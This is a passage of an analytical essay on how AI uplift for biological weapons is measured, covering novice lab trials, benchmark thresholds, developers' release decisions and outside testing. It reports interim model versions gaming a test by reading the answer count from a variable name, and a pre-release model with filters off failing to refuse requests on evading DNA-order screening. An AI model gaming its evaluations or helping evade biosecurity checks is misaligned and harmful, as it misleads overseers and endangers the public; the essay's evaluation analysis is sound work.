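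Hong and colleagues suspect that novices also failed to recognise bad answers or did not know what to ask next. Novices who used the models more were not more successful in cell culture, but this is weak evidence against the value of AI because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident that models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

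### Watching ten people work

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial, with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Over three days, they had to put a ring of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five could use only the internet.

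Three people with o1 and one without it succeeded on the first attempt. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right stage and start protein production. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three without o1, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done without that help.

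The more useful findings came from watching people work. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. They also found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. With o1 these problems seemed to disappear, but participants said its long answers slowed them down. A question set would miss both the nonexistent button and the long answers, since its questions don't cover the equipment in front of the user and its grading rarely penalises an answer for being too long to use.

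Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim to explain how AI helps or fails to help, because people and conditions vary too much for formal significance tests. This undervalues large trials, which can at least rule out large effects. They also advise dividing a protocol into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. That would have helped Hong and colleagues, whose Cambridge trial required participants to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so its results partly reflect who reached that stage.

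### Why the cloning task failed

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the model group's cloning task, looking at the first part, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Participants had to pick which of 17 pieces of DNA would form the two target rings, and then choose a method to join them. Models should be good at this, and a participant who chooses wrongly will fail however good their lab technique is.

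Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people requested materials and that 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 produced both rings, or 21% of those who requested the correct materials. The other 44 apparently failed for lack of practical skill or time.

Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones. Under the original coding, someone who ordered the whole set would have counted as choosing correctly. So they read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

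| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Produced both correct rings | 12 | 17 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. More people failed at choosing the right pieces than at any other stage.

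The 41% is an upper bound for the whole group because the 31 people with an unworkable plan might have done worse at the bench even with a good one. If a share h of them would have succeeded with the right plan, the success rate among all 60 who requested materials would have been

(12 + 31h) / 60

The figure is 20% if none of them would have succeeded, and 41% if they would have done as well as the other 29. People who choose the right pieces are probably more careful or more able in other ways, so the true figure is likely in between. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

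Relying on the last attempt could cause errors in both directions. Someone might have started with the right pieces, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones, so a practical failure would be counted as a planning failure. Someone else might have found the right combination in the final week and run out of time, which would make the practical work look harder than it was.

The reanalysis also leaves out the internet group, which had to make the same choices and produced slightly more correct rings. Hong and colleagues found that people with models made their first request sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models' mistakes therefore explain why the models provided no uplift in cloning, but do not show that people would have done better without models.

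Better advice could have made a noticeable difference. If all 60 people had used the right plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, about 1.75 times the internet group's rate. Even under this generous assumption, more than half of those with the right plan would have failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The newer models recommend the correct pieces and method. They also handle poorly written prompts much better, which matters because novices write many of them. A new trial might find more uplift. But Rodriguez and colleagues chose this part of the task because they expected models to be useful there and could easily check the answers, so the improvement is weaker evidence about steps that depend on manual skill or on noticing that cells look unhealthy.

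### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People on both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge can find support in these results, and they often mean different things by the term. Jia and colleagues distinguish between muscle memory, expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, and knowledge spread across a team. They also rank skills by how long a novice takes to learn them. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, running a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

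The best argument that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier is that only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, despite having a lot of help. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials and DNA already in stock, and a company checked their DNA within a day. They didn't need to work in secret and could fail as often as they liked. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and connect the steps. Correct advice was often not enough, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan still failed. Even trained scientists seem to get less from AI at the bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the lab.

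Jia and colleagues reply that this argument does not distinguish easy skills from hard ones. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in which teams engineer living organisms. Instructions are easy to find, and many protocols tolerate mistakes. Jia and colleagues believe the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. If so, the difficulty of acquiring expert judgement may not do much to prevent misuse.

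The cell culture results support their case. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices without AI succeeded. Hong and colleagues say this rate was much higher than they had anticipated, although their sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. The result shows that many beginners can learn a supposedly tacit skill from public sources in a few weeks.

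Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case proves that one determined person can learn difficult practical work, but it provides little evidence about how many others would fail. It also involves chemistry, which doesn't require keeping anything alive.

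The trial was too short to show how long novices would need to overcome the practical barrier. Its sessions total 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Completion rates would be low in that time whether the barrier takes three months to overcome or ten years. The difference matters greatly for security because a determined attacker could wait three months. A longer trial would help, as would a third group that receives a correct written plan. That group's success rate would measure the practical barrier directly, without inferring it from participants who happened to choose a good plan.

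If judgement is the main obstacle, current models can only partly substitute for it. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench* (unrelated to the older LAB-Bench), gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to decide what to do next. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Novices, unlike experts, probably could not supply such hints. However, the criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so agents may have lost marks for choosing different but sensible experiments.

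Automation could make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. The person making the request needs less practical expertise, but people built the laboratory, prepared the materials and fixed some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA work, with no cells or animals, and did not test how much the system would help a novice.

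### Question scores that predict trial results

Any trial this long tests models that are out of date by the time the results appear. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. SecureBio proposes to keep such trials useful for longer by finding "correlates of uplift", which are question-set scores that predict how much a model would help people in a laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses, called correlates of protection, to estimate how well a vaccine will work.

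The method starts with the trial's records. Suppose participants using one model repeatedly made a common mistake that those using a better model avoided. Researchers would look for questions about that mistake and check whether the better model also scored higher on them. If the pattern held across many mistakes and several models, they could use the questions to estimate a new model's uplift without another trial.

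The cloning figures show why the scores should correspond to particular steps. The success rate of the 77 people is the product of the rates at each stage:

(60/77) × (33/60) × (29/33) × (12/29) = 12/77 ≈ 16%

An overall biology score combines all four factors without separating them. A question about selecting DNA could plausibly predict the second factor, the 55% who used the right pieces, and a question about assembly methods could predict the third. Neither would help much to predict the first, which depends partly on whether people persist long enough to begin, or the last, which depends heavily on work at the bench.

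Researchers would need several kinds of data:

- complete conversations with the models, including any images
- notebooks or observations showing what people did with the advice
- a recorded outcome for every step, so that one early failure does not hide the rest
- scores for the same models on questions matched to those steps
- results from several models of clearly different ability, with random assignment of people to models

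The Cambridge trial supplied much of this evidence, but its participants could switch freely between models, so it cannot show how much uplift each model produced. Rodriguez and colleagues had to combine transcripts and notebooks to discover that the original record of who had requested the right DNA was misleading.

Recruiting enough participants is a serious obstacle if researchers measure only final success. To distinguish a model with which 15% of people complete a task from one with which 25% do, a trial would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result. Choices that depend directly on the model's advice are easier to study. If a better model raised the share of people using the right DNA from 55% to 80%, about 50 people per group who reached that step would be enough. A trial about the size of Active Site's could therefore calibrate questions about planning,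 but probably not questions meant to predict completion.

A reader of SecureBio's essay suggested searching the trial's transcripts for failures that a newer model might have prevented, much as Rodriguez and colleagues later did. The reader also pointed out that this takes many assumptions. Researchers have to assume that the old model's advice caused the failure, that the participant would have asked the new model much the same thing, and that they would have followed the better answer and then succeeded at the bench. Replaying old prompts tests only the quality of the new model's answer. People with a better model would also get further than anyone in the first trial did and ask questions that aren't in the old transcripts.

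Question scores that predict uplift for one kind of user may also fail to predict it for another. Novices in the Cambridge trial had the most trouble choosing DNA, but a trained biologist might do that easily and need help with a rarer problem. The correlation could also weaken as developers train models on similar questions, because scores could then rise without the models giving people better advice. Researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial from time to time to check whether the questions still predict its results.

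## How developers use the scores in release decisions

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) about eleven weeks later, whereas the Cambridge laboratory trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to be published. Developers therefore have to make most release decisions using evidence they can gather in days or weeks, and question scores make up much of it.

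Developers use the scores to make release decisions under their safety frameworks, which are published policies that name levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these policies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median policy scored 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, scored 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable meaning. A developer can therefore publish a model's test score without readers knowing what score would have changed its decision.

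In Ho and Berg's June 2025 survey, question sets made up between about 40% (Anthropic) and 80% (Google DeepMind) of each company's biological tests. Anthropic described ten tests for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, while xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published none. Companies rarely ran each other's private tests, so outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, although it was about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4.

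Score reporting has improved somewhat. xAI, now SpaceXAI, publishes WMDP scores for its Grok models, and Reflection AI ran SecureBio's question sets on 13 open models under the same conditions. But developers still use similar scores in very different ways in release decisions.

### Claude Opus 4 and the failure to rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It designed this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 could give such help, but it wrote, in a passage that Ho and Berg quote, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had stayed below even the company's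 most cautious biological threshold.

Anthropic treated its inability to rule out the capability as sufficient reason to act, though not as proof that the model had it. That is reasonable when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. Because the company still released the model, a false alarm would have led only to extra precautions. Ho and Berg thought the published tests were weak evidence that amateurs could build a bioweapon with a model's help. They agreed with the decision for much the same reason, since weak tests could not rule out that possibility either.

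The thresholds are much harder to defend. Ho and Berg could not find out where Anthropic's fivefold threshold for uplift came from or how the markers had scored the plans. Anthropic was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and said its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Righetti's estimate for a similar step had a very wide range, so a threshold derived this way could reasonably have been set almost anywhere.

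Under a rule of this kind, scores also eventually stop affecting which safeguards a model gets. Once the leading models do well on every available question set, new results can no longer provide the reassurance that low scores once did, and each new flagship model gets the same safeguards. The developer then needs other evidence, such as a convincing laboratory trial, to lower the rating, and harder tests to tell whether a model is approaching the next level up.

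*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, says that under a policy adopted in February 2026, the company gives less weight to yes-or-no capability thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk. The summary lists Mythos Preview as having probably crossed the threshold for help with known weapons, but Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. An overall assessment can include evidence that a cut-off would miss, such as the fatal mistakes that biologists left in their protocols when they used Mythos Preview. It is also harder for outsiders to dispute, because no particular score would show that the company was wrong.

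### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI sorts biological and chemical capability into two levels of concern. A model is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering cycle on its own. Four question sets inform the High rating.

| Question set | Threshold | Source of the threshold | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
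|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above their thresholds, but if refusals earn no marks, the tacit-knowledge result falls below its threshold and only two remain above. The tacit-knowledge scores under the two marking methods imply that the model declined 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. That rate is also above the threshold, but it would overstate how well the model could do on the full set if the questions it declined were harder.

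All four thresholds are based on experts' scores rather than on measurements of what a novice needs. A model at the 80th percentile of virologists might give a novice little usable help, while a model at the 60th might give a lot. OpenAI calls the thresholds "indicative" and does not let any one of them determine the rating by itself, and they probably don't justify heavier reliance than that.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, applies safeguards when it cannot rule out the capability. In its *ChatGPT agent* system card (July 2025), OpenAI rated the product High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices. It used the same precautionary reasoning for GPT-6 Astra and added that laboratory studies might eventually change the rating. By then the Cambridge trial had found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. OpenAI's decision to keep the rating was fair,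 because the trial could not exclude a doubling of novices' success rate and the models were a year out of date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models are High in biology and chemistry as well.

OpenAI suspects that two of the four sets, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, no longer separate its best models, and it is considering retiring them. It had not dropped TroubleshootingBench by October 30. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists it alongside the virology test, open-ended ProtocolQA and a test called "Biorisk knowledge". The tacit-knowledge set does not appear under its old name. Retiring the two sets would have little effect on the High rating, because OpenAI already applies the safeguards. Expert-level quiz scores also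 have little bearing on whether a model has reached Critical, which is still an open question.

### New tests for the Critical level

For the Critical level, OpenAI has mostly replaced questions with prediction tasks, which software grades against laboratory measurements. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tasks. Where OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse, the table gives the better result.

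| What the model predicts | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through different mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations arise as a virus that infects bacteria evolves with its host (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

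These tasks are harmless stand-ins for designing something dangerous, and OpenAI reasons that a model that fails the easier task is unlikely to manage the harder one. This argument holds for a model that has to work from prediction alone. But OpenAI also says that good predictions would reduce trial and error, and an expert with a laboratory can do that trial and error without them. A low score therefore suggests that the model would not save an expert this work, but the model might still help in other ways, such as planning the experiments or interpreting failures.

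The thresholds are also provisional. OpenAI published the thresholds for the three newest tasks together with the first scores, so readers cannot tell whether it set them before it had the results.

One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model saw five candidate proteins and was not told that exactly one would bind to the target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, against a threshold of 30%. Picking one candidate at random would have scored 20%. The score of 0% must therefore partly reflect how the model approached the question, for instance by choosing several candidates or none, but taken at face value it would have counted as evidence against dangerous capability. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name containing "single_true". The other retired test compared the model's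 DNA designs with those of a freely available design program. It scored them using computer predictions of how well each design would bind, not laboratory measurements, so a model could have scored well by copying the mistakes in those predictions.

The GPT-6.2 card has separate sections for tests that inform the High rating, tests that inform the Critical rating, and "informational" assessments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several newer tests. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics and has the model estimate the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench has the model invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology and grades accuracy and novelty separately. In a third test, from Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless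 organisms and must recover from its own mistakes.

That last test is the closest of the three to what an attacker's assistant would have to do, though the simulated laboratory is far better equipped than most attackers' laboratories would be. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it, and will already know GPT-6.2 Astra's score when it does.

### Beam and the comparison with open models

Reflection AI released Beam in November 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The company rated the model's risk "Limited" in all four categories it assessed, including biological and chemical weapons. Under its framework, Limited means the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat relative to comparable open models. The rating therefore depends on how much Beam adds to what people can already download, and the scores are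 evidence of that.

| Question set | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 open models | Highest score | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 1st | 61.0% | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (updated, text only) | 52.0% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% | 33% |
| World Class Biology | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% | 14% |
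| WMDP chemistry | 62.4% | – | 78.2% | – |

Beam is typical of this group. It ranked first on human pathogens, but gave only about one more correct answer than GLM-5.2 across 300 attempts. Reflection AI describes Beam's chemistry knowledge as limited, and Beam's 62.4% is close to GPT-4's 2024 score, although scoring by label probabilities may understate what Beam knows.

Reflection AI would have rated Beam differently under an absolute threshold. Beam scored 52% on the virology questions, far above the 31% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Experts do about equally well on the text-only questions and the full set, so scores on the two are roughly comparable. All 13 models also beat the expert reference on human pathogens, with the lowest scoring 48.3%. OpenAI counts such virology results toward a High rating, but Reflection AI considers them unremarkable because a dozen other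 models have them too.

There is a good argument for the comparison. If an attacker can download Kimi K3, which outscores Beam on most of these tests, withholding Beam protects nobody. Each decision made this way can be correct, however, while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose that every new open model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 10% over the previous one, and that developers regard 10% as immaterial. After ten releases the chance has risen by a factor of

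1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

and no developer has broken its own rule. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. For open models the increase is also permanent, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Developers could avoid the problem by comparing every release with one fixed date. Anthropic did something like this when it measured Mythos Preview's uplift against the tools of 2023.

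Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a science or engineering background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

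The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, and without one it normally couldn't support that conclusion, but the scores were so close to zero that any average benefit was probably small. The trial could still have missed a benefit that only a few users get. If one Beam user in ten could have produced a strong plan, a group of ten would still contain no such person 35% of the time. People with some biology training might also have benefited more from either model, and earlier results suggest that they are the people a model can help most.

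Beam refused 64.6% of the hazardous requests in SecureBio's BioTIER test, while ten of the other models refused 35.9% or less. Refusals are weaker protection in an open model like Beam, because someone who has the weights can retrain it to comply.

### What the 2025 reports left out

Readers need to know how the developer ran the tests to judge any of these decisions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies to develop STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers six things: how the test relates to a threat, how it was built and graded, how the testers got the model's best performance, what the model scored and with what uncertainty, how people or other models compare, and how the developer interpreted the results.

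Three of the eight people who wrote the standard then applied it to spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its ProtocolQA test but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Because the grading took some judgement, two people independently assessed most tests, and the companies could object before publication.

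The answer format can change what the scores appear to show. OpenAI ran the virology test on o3 in a single-answer format and reported 59%, the same as its older model o1, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. When SecureBio tested both models in its stricter multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling of the easier format. OpenAI has since adopted the stricter one, and its GPT-6 Astra card explains the marking rule and where the threshold came from.

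Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* adds expert scores to the same chart, which then shows Gemini beating the experts on three of six tests and roughly matching them on the others. This is far more worrying than steady improvement over earlier models. However, the comparison with experts is slightly unfair, because Gemini's virology score comes from single-answer questions and the experts' scores come from a harder format.

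Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, gave full details of elicitation, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last gap matters most for release decisions, because a conclusion that no result could overturn does not depend on the tests. STREAM measures only how clearly a company describes its tests, so a clear account of a poor test would still score well. The standard also leaves out human trials and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Both have become more important as models' scores on the question sets approach the maximum.

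### Secrecy and outside checks

Developers have good reasons to keep some questions and rubrics private. A question about a difficult step in making a weapon can reveal which steps are difficult, and a rubric can serve as a checklist. Published questions also end up in training data. Reflection AI says the specialists who wrote its trial rubric deliberately left out several key indicators of a successful protocol to keep the rubric from becoming hazardous. This makes the test less valid, because a plan could earn full marks without meeting those indicators.

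OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to try, in a secure setting, to draw dangerous new ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. According to the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI withheld the specific findings and published only the experts' verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Publishing the prompts and answers would have defeated the purpose of the secure setting, so readers cannot check the verdict against the evidence.

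Many of the details that developers omit would be of little use to an attacker. Ho and Berg give as examples the possible range of a score, the elicitation methods and who did the red-teaming. They also note that a company has an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings costs and delays. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the set tested recall of facts or practical planning. STREAM suggests publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed. It also gives credit for withheld details if an independent party confirms them.

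Independent testers with access to the model can check more than people who only read a report about it. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request with the filters off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

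The filters blocked every request in the versions with full safeguards, so the weakness might never have affected ordinary users. But users can sometimes get past a filter, and a company may switch it off for customers it trusts. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge scores would not have revealed the weakness, and the public could not have found it before release.

This arrangement has limits. OpenAI decides who gets early access and for how long, and SecureBio had less than three weeks. SecureBio also used mostly its own question sets, so a second group with different tests might notice things it missed. The case for secrecy covers the questions, the answers and any dangerous findings, but developers could now publish the thresholds, the number of questions and the reasoning behind a decision, which it does not cover.

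### Testing whether a model crosses a threshold

A threshold based on experts' scores does not measure whether people get help from a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this directly, with rules set in advance. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The team comes from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, which also helped Reflection AI with its rubric.

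The framework defines a non-expert, in most fields, as someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the subject. Participants must produce a plan for an attack that could cause at least 100 casualties, or for smuggling nuclear material. One group plans with a search engine on the first day and revises the plan with the model on the second, another uses only the search engine, and a third has the model from the start. This design lets evaluators measure how much the model helps in creating a plan separately from how much it helps in improving one.

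Experts who do not know which plans involved the model rate each one for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The model provides material uplift if, on at least one of these measures, both comparisons satisfy two conditions:

- the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many measures
- the difference is at least 10% of the measure's range

Other criteria are whether the model's instruction is expert-level and whether the plans look likely enough to succeed, compared with real attempts.

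Amazon applied the framework to an unreleased model in a study with 527 participants and 67 experts. The last column below gives the lowest of several average expert estimates.

| Field | Material uplift | Share rated expert-level instruction | Chance of delivering the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

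The model passed the test for expert-level instruction in every field, since the bar was only 10%, but it provided confirmed uplift in just one. Its chemical and radiological results were nearly identical on instruction but differed on uplift. A threshold at the 80th percentile of experts encourages developers to infer uplift from expert-level answers, and these results are a strong reason not to. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a baseline ability that does not distinguish dangerous cases from others.

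Before wider release, Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model on examples aimed at the problem and updating its content filter. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The company could respond this way because it had a clear rule and so knew which result it had to lower.

Because the rule requires both comparisons to succeed, it is better at avoiding false alarms than at catching real uplift. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A model that greatly helps people start a plan but does little to help them revise one would also pass as safe.

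The 10% condition causes a more serious problem when success is rare. It requires a rise of ten percentage points, so a model that raised the chance of success from 1% to 7% would not meet it, despite making success seven times as likely. In at least one set of ratings, biological plans written with the model had an average chance of delivery of only 7%, so that measure could not have met the condition even if plans written without the model had no chance at all. A finding of "no material uplift" in biology is therefore weaker than it sounds, and it would be more informative if the condition set a limit on the ratio as well as the difference.

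Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to recruit 527 participants, and four to six experts rated each plan, for a total of over 2,000 expert readings. They suggest that AI systems could mark the plans first and people could check the marks. Even with that help, a study of this size could not fit into the three weeks that SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers could run one every year or so and use the results to set their question sets' thresholds, which they now mostly base on the test scores of a few dozen experts.
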